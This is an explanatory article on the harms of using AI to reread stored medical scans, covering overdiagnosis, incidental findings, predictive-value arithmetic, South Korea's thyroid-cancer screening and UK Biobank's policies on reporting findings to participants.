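# Harms of rereading medical image archives with AI: overdiagnosis, incidental findings, patient recall and liability

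## What it means to reread an imaging archive with AI

Archive rereading means using artificial intelligence to examine medical scans that a hospital took, reported and stored months or years earlier. When a patient has an X-ray, a mammogram or a CT scan (a set of cross-sectional X-ray pictures), a radiologist reads the images to answer the referring doctor's question and writes a report. The hospital then stores the images in a digital archive, called a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where they may go unopened for years. Software can now search these images, at little cost per scan, for disease that the radiologist missed or never looked for.

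Researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York ran an AI model over 538,946 stored CT scans of 283,499 patients, taken between 2003 and 2024, to measure the bone density of the spine. Low density is a sign of osteoporosis, the thinning of bone that leads to fractures. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes the project in *AI Succeeds at Opportunistic Screening for Osteoporosis*. Three radiologists checked whether the software had found the right bones and measured in the right place on 1,496 of the scans, and they agreed with it more than 99% of the time. This check doesn't show whether patients break fewer bones as a result of the screening.

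### From stored scan to treatment

The first step is to select scans, since only some can show a given disease. *Opportunistic diagnosis of osteoporosis, fragile bone strength and vertebral fractures* describes a commercial service for finding spine fractures, which searches a hospital's image archive (PACS) for CT scans that happen to include the spine. The hospital also has to decide how far back to search and which patients to leave out.

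The AI then flags scans that may show a particular finding. At this stage, no doctor has checked the flags. HealthVCF, a program made by Nanox AI, flags a CT scan when a vertebra appears to have lost more than a quarter of its height, which suggests a fracture. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) followed five hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) that set out to use HealthVCF on existing CT scans.

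Next, someone must compare each flag with the medical record to see whether the patient already has the diagnosis, is on treatment or has died. A radiologist or another trained reader also looks at the images, and a hospital can do these two checks in either order. It makes sense to notify the patient, the patient's doctor or both only after these checks. At one of the NHS hospitals, a short code in the radiology report triggered an automatic referral to the fracture-prevention clinic, while at the others the clinic could export a spreadsheet of confirmed cases. Further tests follow notification, and treatment comes last. At NYU Langone, a dedicated team contacts patients whose CT scans show bone loss, books a DXA scan (the standard X-ray test of bone density) and arranges a specialist referral for those who need treatment.

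A finding can get lost at each hand-over. *Opportunistic computed tomography assessment of bone, muscle, and adipose tissue* therefore recommends that a hospital name in advance who verifies a measurement, who receives it and tells the patient, who may order the confirming test, and who records that the follow-up took place. Preparation is also slow. The NHS hospitals needed 5 to 13 months to get data-protection approval, and those that continued needed another 7 to 13 months before the software analysed its first scan. One withdrew after its data-protection staff raised questions about indemnity and procurement.

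### Old scans, new scans and stored reports

Much of the evidence on AI in radiology comes from scans that were only minutes or days old. In same-day reading, the software examines each new scan before a radiologist reports it and moves urgent cases up the queue. Laurens Topff, a radiologist at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, tested this for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs of cancer patients, and the time to diagnosis fell from days to one hour (RSNA, *AI Tools Can Aid in Identifying Incidental Findings*). When the software reads a scan this soon, the doctor who ordered it is still expecting a result and the patient is still under care.

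Opportunistic screening means using a scan taken for one reason to look for a different disease or risk. It can be done on new scans or on stored ones, as at NYU, so it overlaps with archive rereading, a term that describes when the software reads a scan rather than what it looks for. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes screening on new scans. Hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania ran AI over 494,688 routine chest X-rays between January 2025 and August 2026, whatever the reason for the X-ray, and sent patients with suspicious findings for a CT scan within 29 days. Results from new scans indicate fairly well how accurately software recognises a disease, but they reveal little about what happens when a finding is reported five years late.

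Other software searches old written reports, not images, for findings that a radiologist described but nobody acted on. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Safety Net for Incidentally Identified Lung Nodules*, 117 of 389 clinically significant nodules (small spots in the lung) had not received appropriate follow-up. Searching reports is easier than rereading images because a radiologist has already confirmed that the spot is there.

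### What the years do to a finding

In a Welsh study done without AI, *Prevalence of Vertebral Fractures in CTPA's in Adults Aged 75 and Older*, Jones, Singh and colleagues (2020) reread the emergency chest scans of 161 patients from 2015. All had been acutely unwell, and their doctors had suspected a clot in the lung. A medical student looked for spine fractures, and a consultant radiologist checked any that the original report had left out. Of the 54 patients with a fracture, 31 had original reports that didn't mention it.

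On its own, that is a strong argument for rereading, but 86 of the 161 patients had died by June 2019, including 37 of the 54 with fractures. A hospital that reread the scans then and wrote to everyone with a fracture would have sent more than two-thirds of its letters to patients who had died. Also, 17 of the 54 had received osteoporosis treatment before the 2015 scan. These patients were old and very ill, so the figures are extreme. But a Danish trial of HealthVCF on new scans, reported in *Opportunistic Identification of Vertebral Compression Fractures on CT Scans* (Bendtsen and Hitz, 2024), found a similar pattern: 46% of 538 patients with confirmed fractures were already known to have osteoporosis, and 18% died within six months.

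Patients may have moved or changed doctors since an old scan. Some have had a newer scan, which may show whether a spot has grown. One that has not grown in several years is less worrying than a new one. In the American College of Radiology's ACR Bulletin (2023), radiologists at Emory University listed the age of the scans and the chance of still reaching the patients among the factors to consider before promising to report every old finding.

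These patients also never agreed to be screened. A woman invited for a mammogram can read the leaflet and decline. A man who had a CT scan after a car crash consented to a search for injuries, but six years later he may get a letter about his arteries, which he never asked anyone to check.

### Three ways a flag can lead to harm

A false positive is a flag, or a doctor's reading, that further checking shows to be wrong. For example, the software marks a vertebra as crushed, but a radiographer opens the scan and finds the spine intact. Catching the error at this review takes a few minutes of staff time. If the review misses it, the patient may have tests for a fracture they never had.

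An incidental finding is a real abnormality unrelated to the reason for the scan. *First do no harm in responding to incidental imaging findings* (Scott, Slavotinek and Glasziou, 2023) gives the example of a CT scan for a suspected lung clot that shows a nodule but no clot. Such findings appear on 20–40% of CT and MRI scans. In one emergency department the paper cites, a quarter of the scans for suspected clots showed a nodule or an enlarged lymph gland, while only a tenth showed a clot. At least 85% of such nodules prove benign, but identifying the others can take repeat scans or a biopsy. The chain of tests, referrals and treatments that follows an incidental finding is called a cascade.

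Overdiagnosis is the correct diagnosis of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. Suppose that a reread finds a small, slow-growing kidney cancer in a man of 80. A biopsy confirms it, a surgeon removes the kidney, and he dies of heart failure at 83, before the tumour would have caused symptoms. *Screening and overdiagnosis* counts a case as overdiagnosis if the patient would have died of another cause before the first symptom, and the idea applies to osteoporosis or high blood pressure as much as to cancer. The reread was correct, so more accurate software would not have helped him. His doctors could not have known that he was overdiagnosed, because once the tumour was removed, they could not observe what it would have done. Researchers have to infer overdiagnosis from whole populations, as they did with thyroid cancer in South Korea.

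### How many flags are right

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. In the Danish trial, radiographers read 1,000 randomly chosen scans without seeing HealthVCF's results. They found fractures on 95 scans, and the software had flagged 65 of these, a sensitivity of 68%. It had correctly left 824 of the other 905 unflagged, a specificity of 91%.

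A patient who gets a letter wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that the flag is right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on how common the disease is among the people scanned:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Prevalence here is the share of people who have the disease. If an archive holds 100,000 scans, one per person, and 2 in every 1,000 people have an undiagnosed case, then 200 people have the disease and 99,800 do not. Software with 90% sensitivity flags 180 of the 200. Its specificity determines how many of the 99,800 it also flags.

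| | 95% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 180 | 180 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 20 |
| False flags | 4,990 | 998 |
| All flags | 5,170 | 1,178 |
| Share of flags that are right (PPV) | 3.5% | 15.3% |

Even at 95% specificity, there are about 28 false flags for every true one. The Danish radiographers spent 5 to 10 minutes on each flagged scan. At that pace, the 5,170 flags would take 430 to 860 hours to review, and the 1,178 flags would take roughly 100 to 200 hours.

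Prevalence matters as much. In the Danish sample, nearly one scan in ten showed a fracture, so 65 of the 146 flags (45%) were correct. If equally accurate software looked for a condition that affects 2 people in 1,000, about 1.5% of its flags would be correct. Prevalence in an archive tends to be low, because the disease is rarer among the patients who remain after the hospital sets aside everyone already diagnosed.

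The assumed 90% sensitivity may also be too high. Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, tested two programs that read new scans for lung clots across Emory's hospitals. The program for unsuspected clots had a sensitivity of 73.5%, against 89.7% in the data submitted to the US regulator. The other, built for patients with a suspected clot, detected 99.3% of the largest clots but 72.9% of those in the smallest branches. Radiologists also tend to miss small clots, and a reread is meant to find what they missed. The program for unsuspected clots did reach a specificity of 99.8%. With that figure in the worked example, and sensitivity still at 90%, false flags would drop to about 200 and nearly half of all flags would be correct. However, the researchers treated the radiologists' reports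 as the truth, so a clot that the software detected but the radiologist missed counted as a false flag.

### Why early diagnosis can look better than it is

Lead time is the period by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* gives the example of a man who is diagnosed with lung cancer at 67, after a cough and weight loss, and dies at 70. If a scan had found the tumour when he was 60 and he had still died at 70, he would count as a five-year survivor without having lived any longer. Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, which *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* describes as a lead time longer than the patient's remaining life.

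Any lead time gained by rereading an old scan begins when somebody tells the patient about the finding. If a tumour was visible on a scan from 2021 but the patient wasn't told until 2026, five years of possible lead time have been lost. A study that shows AI could have spotted a cancer years before its diagnosis therefore measures what prompt reading might have achieved, and rereading the scan today cannot recover those years.

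Length bias is the tendency of screening to find slow-growing disease, which stays detectable for longer before it causes symptoms. Rereading archives should make this bias worse. Within five years of a scan, an aggressive cancer will usually have caused symptoms or killed the patient, so the undiagnosed cases among living patients tend to be slow-growing and harmless. Because of biases like this, the National Cancer Institute does not accept longer survival or a larger number of early-stage cancers as proof that screening saves lives. It asks for randomised trials with deaths as the outcome. The closest evidence of this kind for rereading so far comes from a set of trials on calcium in the coronary arteries.

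### The case for rereading and the case against

Radiologists sometimes leave treatable disease out of their reports. An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a swelling of the body's main artery that usually causes no symptoms before it ruptures, and about 80% of people whose aneurysm ruptures die. *Diagnostic Accuracy of AI for Opportunistic Screening of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm* collects audits of past CT scans, which found unreported aneurysms in as few as 1 of 261 patients and as many as 187 of 3,246. Rereading existing images involves no additional radiation and takes none of the patient's time, though a follow-up CT scan involves both. *Coronary artery calcium score* describes the same advantage for opportunistic screening in general. Few people get the screening tests meant for them. For example, only one in five eligible Americans has been screened for osteoporosis, according to the NYU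 team.

In *AI and Incidental Findings*, Cyphers, Krishnasamy and Weintraub argue that if software makes it easy to find patients whose results were overlooked, hospitals have a moral duty to look for them. They borrow the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who ought to rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond because doing so would only muddy their clothes. But they are writing about software that searches recent written reports, and they concede that the duty lapses when the work draws staff away from current patients, or when the findings are so old that a warning would come too late or merely frighten the patient. The argument is harder to apply to images, because an expert must reread every image the software flags, and the arithmetic above makes it difficult to call that work easy.

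The case against rereading archives concerns what happens after the AI flags a finding. Scott and colleagues point to kidney cancer, where two decades of increased imaging produced many more diagnoses and more operations, with no reported fall in deaths. Following up old findings also takes scanner time and clinic appointments away from people who are ill now. Even a correct and useful finding may not lead to further tests or treatment. Of the 223 Danish patients who were alive after six months and had not been known to have osteoporosis, 37 were referred for a bone density scan and 23 started treatment. NYU has a team meant to ensure that findings are followed up, but Georg Feuerriegel, a radiologist who co-wrote an editorial on the NYU study, cautions that researchers have not yet established which combination of screening and follow-up, if any, leaves patients better off.

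## Thyroid cancer in South Korea: how screening produces overdiagnosis

In 1999 the South Korean government began a national cancer-screening programme. It left out the thyroid, a hormone-producing gland at the front of the neck, but many clinics offered to check it with ultrasound for an extra $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2014) that by 2011 doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate, while its death rate had stayed level. Rereading archives with AI would also make it cheap to search people without symptoms for a disease that many of them carry harmlessly, although the Korean clinics were examining healthy people and reading the images on the spot, without AI.

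### A cheap addition to the health check

Patients paid for the thyroid check themselves. H. Gilbert Welch, the American physician who co-wrote the 2014 article, told The ASCO Post that clinics already had the machines, found the extra service easy to sell and then earned more from the biopsies (*South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*). The check often came with other scans. *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* analyses a 2014 survey of 2,270 Korean women, a quarter of whom had had thyroid screening. The odds of having had it were 2.7 times as high among women who had had a breast ultrasound as among those with no breast screening.

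Ultrasound finds thyroid nodules (lumps) in up to 67% of people scanned, according to *Incidentalomas* (Chojniak, 2015). To find out whether a nodule is cancer, a doctor draws out cells with a fine needle. In South Korea, a minority of these needle biopsies led to a cancer diagnosis, 36.5% in 2004 and 25.1% in 2011, according to insurance records cited in *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021).

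Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea*, sampled 5,796 patients from the national cancer registry who were diagnosed in 1999, 2005 or 2008, and used hospital records to determine how each tumour was found. Between 1999 and 2008 the annual rate of diagnosis rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people, and tumours smaller than 20 mm made up 94% of the increase. Screening found 15% of the sampled tumours in 1999 and 56% in 2008, and the median tumour size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm. The rate of tumours found through symptoms and measuring 30 mm or more did not change. If a new cause had been giving more Koreans thyroid cancer, these large tumours should have become more common too.

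Park and colleagues concluded that screening can find harmless thyroid tumours even after they have spread locally. About 62% of the increase consisted of cancers that had grown just beyond the thyroid or reached nearby lymph nodes, which doctors usually take as a sign of danger. However, cancers with distant spread hardly increased, and more than a fifth of the tumours under 10 mm had already reached the lymph nodes. A doctor therefore can't assume that a small tumour with an affected lymph node needed to be found.

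In *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, richer Koreans had more thyroid screening, more diagnoses and more surgical complications than poorer Koreans, but a lower death rate from thyroid cancer. Early detection may not be the reason for the lower death rate, because richer people also had fewer deaths from lung cancer and stroke.

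### Operations and complications

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, used national insurance records to follow 434,228 people diagnosed between 2005 and 2018. About nine in ten had surgery. Of all patients, 66% had the whole thyroid removed and 24% had part of it removed. About 44% received radioactive iodine, which destroys remaining thyroid tissue, and 92% were prescribed replacement thyroid hormone for more than 90 days. Patients with no thyroid need the hormone for life.

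Overdiagnosed patients who have thyroid surgery face its risks with no prospect of benefit. Ahn, Kim and Welch also reported insurance claims from more than 15,000 Koreans who had the surgery. Eleven per cent developed hypoparathyroidism, a shortage of the hormone that maintains blood calcium, which happens when surgery damages the small glands beside the thyroid. Another 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Hypoparathyroidism after surgery peaked in 2012 at 7 cases per 100,000 Koreans (Shim, 2020, *Incidence of hypoparathyroidism on the wane*), or roughly 3,500 cases in a country of about 50 million people.

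### Did the screening save anyone?

The death rate was nearly flat, but Oh and colleagues found that it began to fall in 2002 among men and in 2004 among women, and that diagnoses of cancer with distant spread fell from 2010. They suggest that screening may have caught some cancers before they spread, although their study can't separate this from other causes, such as better treatment.

Thyroid cancer kills about 0.5 in every 100,000 Koreans a year, according to *Thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy positively correlates with increased diagnosis of thyroid cancer*. Between 1999 and 2012, the annual rate of diagnosis rose by 57 per 100,000. Even on the generous assumption that screening had halved the death rate, and so prevented another 0.5 deaths per 100,000 each year, doctors would still have made more than 100 extra diagnoses for each death prevented.

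### Diagnoses fall, then rise again

In 2014 a group of Korean doctors urged the public, in print and on television, not to have thyroid screening, according to MDedge's *Thyroid cancer overdiagnosis reaches beyond affluent regions*. Ahn and Welch's 2015 letter, *South Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic" – Turning the Tide*, reported a steep drop in thyroid operations. The registry recorded 128,909 new cases of thyroid cancer in 2011–2013 and 82,464 in 2014–2016. By 2016 the rate of hypoparathyroidism after surgery had fallen to less than half its peak.

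The campaign probably caused only part of the decline. Oh and colleagues point out that diagnoses peaked in 2012 and were already falling in 2013. They think a change in biopsy guidelines may have started the decline. In 2010, Korean specialists advised against biopsying nodules under 5 mm unless there were signs of cancer, such as an affected lymph node. Surgeons may also have removed so many small cancers that fewer remained to find.

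Some doctors worry that the retreat from screening went too far. Kim and colleagues found that thyroid cancer killed 1.94 per 1,000 patients per year among those diagnosed in 2005, 0.76 among those diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018, and they ask whether doctors are now overlooking dangerous tumours. Part of the rise comes from diagnosing fewer harmless cases. These cases add patients but no deaths, so when doctors stop diagnosing them, the death rate per patient goes up even if the same number of people die. Deaths within a year of diagnosis fit this explanation, because they were least frequent among patients diagnosed in 2012–2014, when diagnoses were near their peak, and similarly higher among those diagnosed before and after. But the insurance records don't include tumour stage, so we can't tell from them whether doctors also missed some dangerous cancers.

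*Shifting Cancer Landscapes in Korea* (Jung and Jung, 2026) describes a renewed rise in diagnoses in recent years, after the earlier decline. Doctors diagnosed 35,440 thyroid cancers in 2023, against 3,407 in 1999, according to *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types*, and thyroid cancer was again the most common cancer in the country. The five-year relative survival rate, which compares patients with the general population, was 100.1% for people diagnosed in 2018–2022 (The Korea Times, 2024). Patients therefore survived at a slightly higher rate than the general population, probably because many of them had a tumour that posed no threat and because people who go for check-ups tend to be healthier than average.

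### How researchers estimate overdiagnosis

Autopsies show how much undiagnosed cancer a population carries. By 1947, pathologists had noticed that thyroid cancer rarely caused death but was common in the bodies of people who had died of something else. Later studies found it in over a third of adults, according to an article on the Genetic Literacy Project website. That share is roughly the most that a very thorough search could find. Doctors will overdiagnose a smaller share, which depends on how many people they scan and how small a nodule they will biopsy.

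Population studies estimate overdiagnosis by comparing the number of diagnoses with the number expected without screening. The International Agency for Research on Cancer applied this method to registry data from 12 countries and attributed much of the growth in thyroid cancer in several rich countries to overdiagnosis, as ecancer reported. But nobody can observe the expected number, and if the disease is truly becoming more common, the method counts real new cases as overdiagnosis. For this reason, a summary by the American Thyroid Association does not rule out a true rise in Korea, where cancers found through symptoms also increased. Nearly all of that increase, however, was in tumours under 20 mm, which suggests that doctors were scanning more necks. The case for a true rise is stronger in the United States, where researchers have found increases in large tumours as well as small ones.

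A randomised trial supplies the expected number directly, because chance decides who has the screening. At first the screened group has more cancers, partly because of lead time. After screening stops, the comparison group should catch up as its cancers begin to cause symptoms. Any excess that never disappears is overdiagnosis. For two groups of equal size,

$$\text{overdiagnosed share} = \frac{C_{\text{screened}} - C_{\text{comparison}}}{D}$$

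where $C$ is the number of cancers in each group and $D$ is the number that screening detected.

In the US National Lung Screening Trial, the estimate of overdiagnosis fell with longer follow-up. The trial gave about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers either three yearly CT scans or three yearly chest X-rays. Patz and colleagues (2014), in *Overdiagnosis in Low-Dose Computed Tomography Screening for Lung Cancer*, counted 1,089 lung cancers in the CT group and 969 in the X-ray group after about six years. The excess of 120 implied that 18.5% of the 649 cancers detected by CT screening were overdiagnosed, or 11% of all cancers in the CT group. By 2019, with about 11 years of follow-up, the trial's researchers had counted 1,701 cancers in the CT group and 1,681 in the X-ray group. The excess had shrunk to 20, or 3% of the cancers that screening had detected, so most of the apparent overdiagnosis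 had been lead time.

Results from heavy smokers may not apply to other people. In Taiwan, hospitals promoted CT screening to women, few of whom smoke. *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis Among Asian Women* (Gao and colleagues, 2022) found that the rate of early-stage lung cancer in women rose from 2.3 to 14.4 per 100,000 between 2004 and 2018. The rate of later-stage cancer stayed at about 19 per 100,000, when it should have fallen if CT had been catching dangerous cancers early. This is close to the Korean thyroid pattern, whereas CT screening for lung cancer produced little lasting excess among American smokers. A hospital archive contains scans from both heavy smokers and other people, so a single overdiagnosis figure for "lung cancer on CT" would mislead.

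Estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening also vary widely. A study of more than 57,000 women in the British programme, described in AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, produced one of the lower estimates, 3.7% of the cancers that screening detected. The Korean experience does not apply to every cancer, so the share of harmless tumours has to be estimated for each disease and group of patients.

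### What AI learns from pathologists' labels

Software that detects cancer usually learns from images that people have labelled. Welch and the dermatologist Adewole Adamson argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2019 that these labels build overdiagnosis into the software. They repeated the argument in the Miami Herald article *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, after Google researchers reported that an AI system read mammograms better than radiologists.

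An image is labelled "cancer" when a pathologist examines a biopsy under a microscope and decides that the cells meet the definition. That definition describes how the cells look at one moment, but patients need to know whether the tumour will go on to cause symptoms or kill them. Adamson and Welch wrote, in a passage quoted by Healthcare IT News, that "there is no single right answer to the question, 'What constitutes cancer?'" Pathologists disagree most about small, early tumours. Software trained on their diagnoses learns to find whatever they call cancer, including harmless tumours. If it also detects fainter abnormalities than a radiologist would, pathologists will receive more borderline tissue and call some of it cancer. Making the software more accurate does not help, because its accuracy is measured by agreement with the pathologists' labels.

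In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a small test of software for prostate biopsies, two specialist pathologists decided which slides showed cancer. The AI flagged all 109 of them, while the consensus of 11 other pathologists missed two, both with small areas of low-grade cancer. The AI did better by the study's measure, but finding those two cancers may not have helped the patients. Two slides prove little, but they are the kind of extra finding that Adamson and Welch had in mind. Evans and Snead (2024) complain more broadly, in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*, that developers mostly judge such tools by technical accuracy and often know little about how the errors affect patients.

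Labels do not have to be yes or no, however. *Enhancements in Radiological Detection of Metastatic Lymph Nodes* describes an attempt to train an AI on a graded scale, because it learned little about intermediate cases from yes-or-no labels. Adamson and Welch proposed that a panel of pathologists examine each biopsy and sort it into agreed cancer, agreed not cancer, or disputed. Doctors could then consider gentler treatment for the disputed group. This might help where pathologists tend to disagree about the harmless tumours, but it would probably have done little in Korea. Over 95% of the tumours at the peak were papillary cancers, a familiar type, and a panel could agree that a tumour is papillary cancer without knowing whether it will ever cause harm.

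Another answer is to use AI to choose whom to screen. The Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse* gives the example of iBRISK, which estimates a patient's risk of breast cancer so doctors can direct further tests to the people most likely to benefit. The article acknowledges that fewer false positives would not by themselves reduce overdiagnosis.

Doctors can also limit the harm after detection. Welch favours monitoring small thyroid cancers with regular scans, but few patients accepted this when the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York offered it. Waiting is hard after a cancer diagnosis, so he prefers to stop before that point. He supports guidance from the American College of Radiology that most nodules under 1.5 cm found by chance need no further tests, with a limit of 1 cm for patients under 35. A hospital could build the same rule into software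 that rereads neck and chest scans, so that the software doesn't flag small nodules.

### Why old scans may make overdiagnosis worse

Adamson and Welch were writing about new scans. On old scans, length bias makes an even larger share of the undiscovered cancers harmless. Suppose, using numbers assumed for illustration, that a set of five-year-old scans contains 100 aggressive cancers and 100 harmless ones, all missed when the scans were new. Since then, 90 of the aggressive cancers have caused symptoms and been diagnosed, while doctors have come across only 5 of the harmless ones.

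| Assumed numbers | Aggressive | Harmless | Share harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the scans when new | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Diagnosed in the next five years | 90 | 5 | 5% |
| Left for AI to find | 10 | 95 | 90% |

An AI that detects both kinds equally well would have found one harmless cancer for every aggressive one if it had read the scans when they were new. Five years later it finds 9.5 harmless cancers for every aggressive one. In general, if $A$ aggressive and $H$ harmless cancers were visible at the start, and doctors have since diagnosed fractions $a$ and $h$ of them, then

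$$\frac{\text{harmless left}}{\text{aggressive left}} = \frac{H}{A} \times \frac{1-h}{1-a} = \frac{100}{100} \times \frac{0.95}{0.10} = 9.5$$

The result depends heavily on $a$. If only half of the aggressive cancers had been found, 50 would remain beside the 95 harmless ones, and the harmless share would be 66%. Real tumours also don't divide neatly into harmless and aggressive. Some grow slowly for years and then kill, and a five-year-old scan might still give useful warning of them. But some of the ten aggressive cancers left in the original example may already be incurable.

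If a patient has had a later scan, checking it for growth can offset some of this. Suppose that later scans exist for all 105 patients, that all ten aggressive cancers have grown and that 80 of the 95 harmless ones have not. Doctors would then need to pursue 25 lesions instead of 105, and 10 of the 25 would be aggressive. For a patient with no later scan, the hospital would have to arrange one, but the old image would serve as the baseline, so a single new scan could show whether the lesion had grown, which normally takes years of repeat imaging. Growth is still an imperfect guide, because a tumour that has grown a few millimetres in five years may never trouble a man of 80.

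## UK Biobank: what happens when every scan is checked for incidental findings

The Korean clinics were searching for one disease, but a radiologist who checks a whole-body scan for anything abnormal can find dozens. Someone then has to decide which of them to tell the person about. UK Biobank, a research project that follows the health of 500,000 British volunteers, faced this decision when it set out to scan 100,000 of them. It tried two policies on the same 1,000 people, scanned in 2014, and followed up everyone who received a letter about a finding. The scans were new, people read them without AI, and the letters went out within a few weeks. The comparison is still relevant to archives because one policy required checking every scan, which AI makes easy.

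### Two policies for the same thousand people

The volunteers, whose average age was 62, had magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain, heart and body, and a DXA scan. Under the first policy, the radiographers who operated the scanners passed images to a radiologist if they happened to notice something worrying. They had no special training in interpreting images, and UK Biobank told them neither to look for abnormalities nor to avoid looking. Under the second policy, a radiologist reviewed every image. A finding counted as potentially serious if it suggested a condition that could threaten life or substantially affect major body functions or quality of life.

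*Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) reports that radiographers passed on the scans of 66 people, and radiologists confirmed a potentially serious finding in 18 of them. The full review identified 179 people with such findings, including the same 18. Two doctors then used questionnaires and clinical letters to judge each person's final diagnosis.

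| Per 1,000 people scanned | Radiographers pass on what worries them | Radiologists review every scan |
|---|---|---|
| People with a potentially serious finding | 18 | 179 |
| Serious disease in the end | 5 | 21 |
| No serious disease established | 13 | 158 |
| Share with serious disease | 28% | 12% |

The second policy meant writing to 161 more people than the first, and 16 of them had serious disease, including three with lung tumours, one with a pancreatic tumour and three with aortic aneurysms. Gibson and colleagues call the other findings false positives, but many were real abnormalities that proved benign or that the person's doctor already knew about.

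The yield of serious disease varied by body part. Of the 67 people sent letters after heart MRI, 13 had serious disease. Body MRI led to letters for 68 people, mostly about suspected problems in the abdomen, and only three had serious disease. A hospital could therefore check some organs on every scan but not others.

UK Biobank used only the first policy for the next 6,334 people. *Factors associated with potentially serious incidental findings and with serious final diagnoses* (Gibson, Nolan and colleagues, 2019) reported that 104 of them had a potentially serious finding and that 33 of those 104 had serious disease. For the brain, the radiographers may have done nearly as well as the full review. Their policy led to a serious diagnosis in 0.2% of people, compared with 0.4% under full review, and chance could explain the difference. For the heart, the figures were 0.2% and 1.3%. Age was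 the only personal characteristic clearly linked to serious disease. The odds of a serious diagnosis were about three times as high for people aged 67 to 79 as for those aged 44 to 58.

### What the letters set off

Of the 170 people with follow-up information, 153 went on to have tests, referrals or treatment. Another scan was the most common step (134 people), followed by referral to a specialist (109). Most of the 153 turned out to have no serious disease. Invasive procedures and operations were much more common among people with serious disease (61%) than among those without it (8%). But because far more people had no serious disease, almost equal numbers in each group had an invasive procedure, 11 with serious disease and 12 without.

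Six months after the scan, 21 of 124 people (17%) reported an effect on their own or their family's emotional wellbeing. Eleven (9%) reported an effect on their insurance or finances, and seven (6%) on their work or daily activities. The 17% figure probably understates how many people worried, because another 62 people or their GPs mentioned worry unprompted. One participant, whose serious diagnosis had led to a dangerous operation, felt "mugged by medical technology". Of the 15 people with serious disease who answered a question about their health, six said it was worse than before the scan and none said it was better, although six months may be too soon for treatment to show a benefit.

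Even so, 142 of 145 people were glad to have been told. Their GPs judged that the letter had done more good than harm for 51 patients and more harm than good for 35. Patients' gratitude is weak evidence of benefit, because someone who gets an all-clear after a scare may be grateful for the warning as well as the all-clear, and overdiagnosed patients never find out that they were overdiagnosed. Only 37% of participants thought that people should always be told of a potentially serious finding, and about a third of those who answered this question twice changed their minds within months.

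### Why UK Biobank chose the narrower policy

If the results are scaled up to 100,000 people, a full review would lead to 2,100 serious diagnoses, compared with 500 under the radiographers' policy. But 15,800 people with no serious disease would also receive letters, compared with 1,300. UK Biobank chose the radiographers' policy.

UK Biobank's main reason for not routinely checking scans for disease was that it runs a research project, not a health service. *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants* explains that participants agree to the scans on the understanding that nobody will routinely check them for disease. Gibson and colleagues argue that a missed disease leaves a participant no worse off than before the scan, whereas a needless biopsy harms the participant and uses NHS time that other patients need. Cost-effectiveness played no part in the decision. UK Biobank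 also considered reporting no findings at all, but its legal advice was that it probably owed participants some care, to the standard of what a competent research radiographer would notice and report.

The claim that a missed disease leaves participants no worse off assumes that they don't take silence as an all-clear. A participant who does may put off seeing a doctor about a cough. UK Biobank's leaflets now stress that the scan is not a health check. Yet even among volunteers who had read the leaflets, a quarter of those who answered a questionnaire wrongly believed that they could choose whether to be told about incidental findings. The claim is also weaker for a hospital, which took the scan to care for the patient.

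The study measures what happens after people receive a letter, but it can't show whether the letter helped. Everyone with a confirmed finding received one, so there is no comparison group of people who weren't told about their tumours or aneurysms. Some of the 21 people with serious disease might never have become ill from it. UK Biobank's volunteers are also unusual, since only 5.5% of those originally invited joined. Hospital patients are sicker, and a larger share of their findings may be serious.

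### How common incidental findings are in ordinary care

*Incidental Findings and Low-Value Care* (Davenport, 2023) reports at least one incidental finding on 15–30% of examinations across all types of imaging, compared with 20–40% for CT. The type of scan explains part of the spread. *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (O'Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues, 2018) combined 20 systematic reviews covering 627,073 patients. Incidental findings appeared on 45% of chest CT scans, 34% of heart MRI scans and 22% of brain MRI scans, but on only 2% of whole-body PET scans, which use a radioactive tracer to show active tissue.

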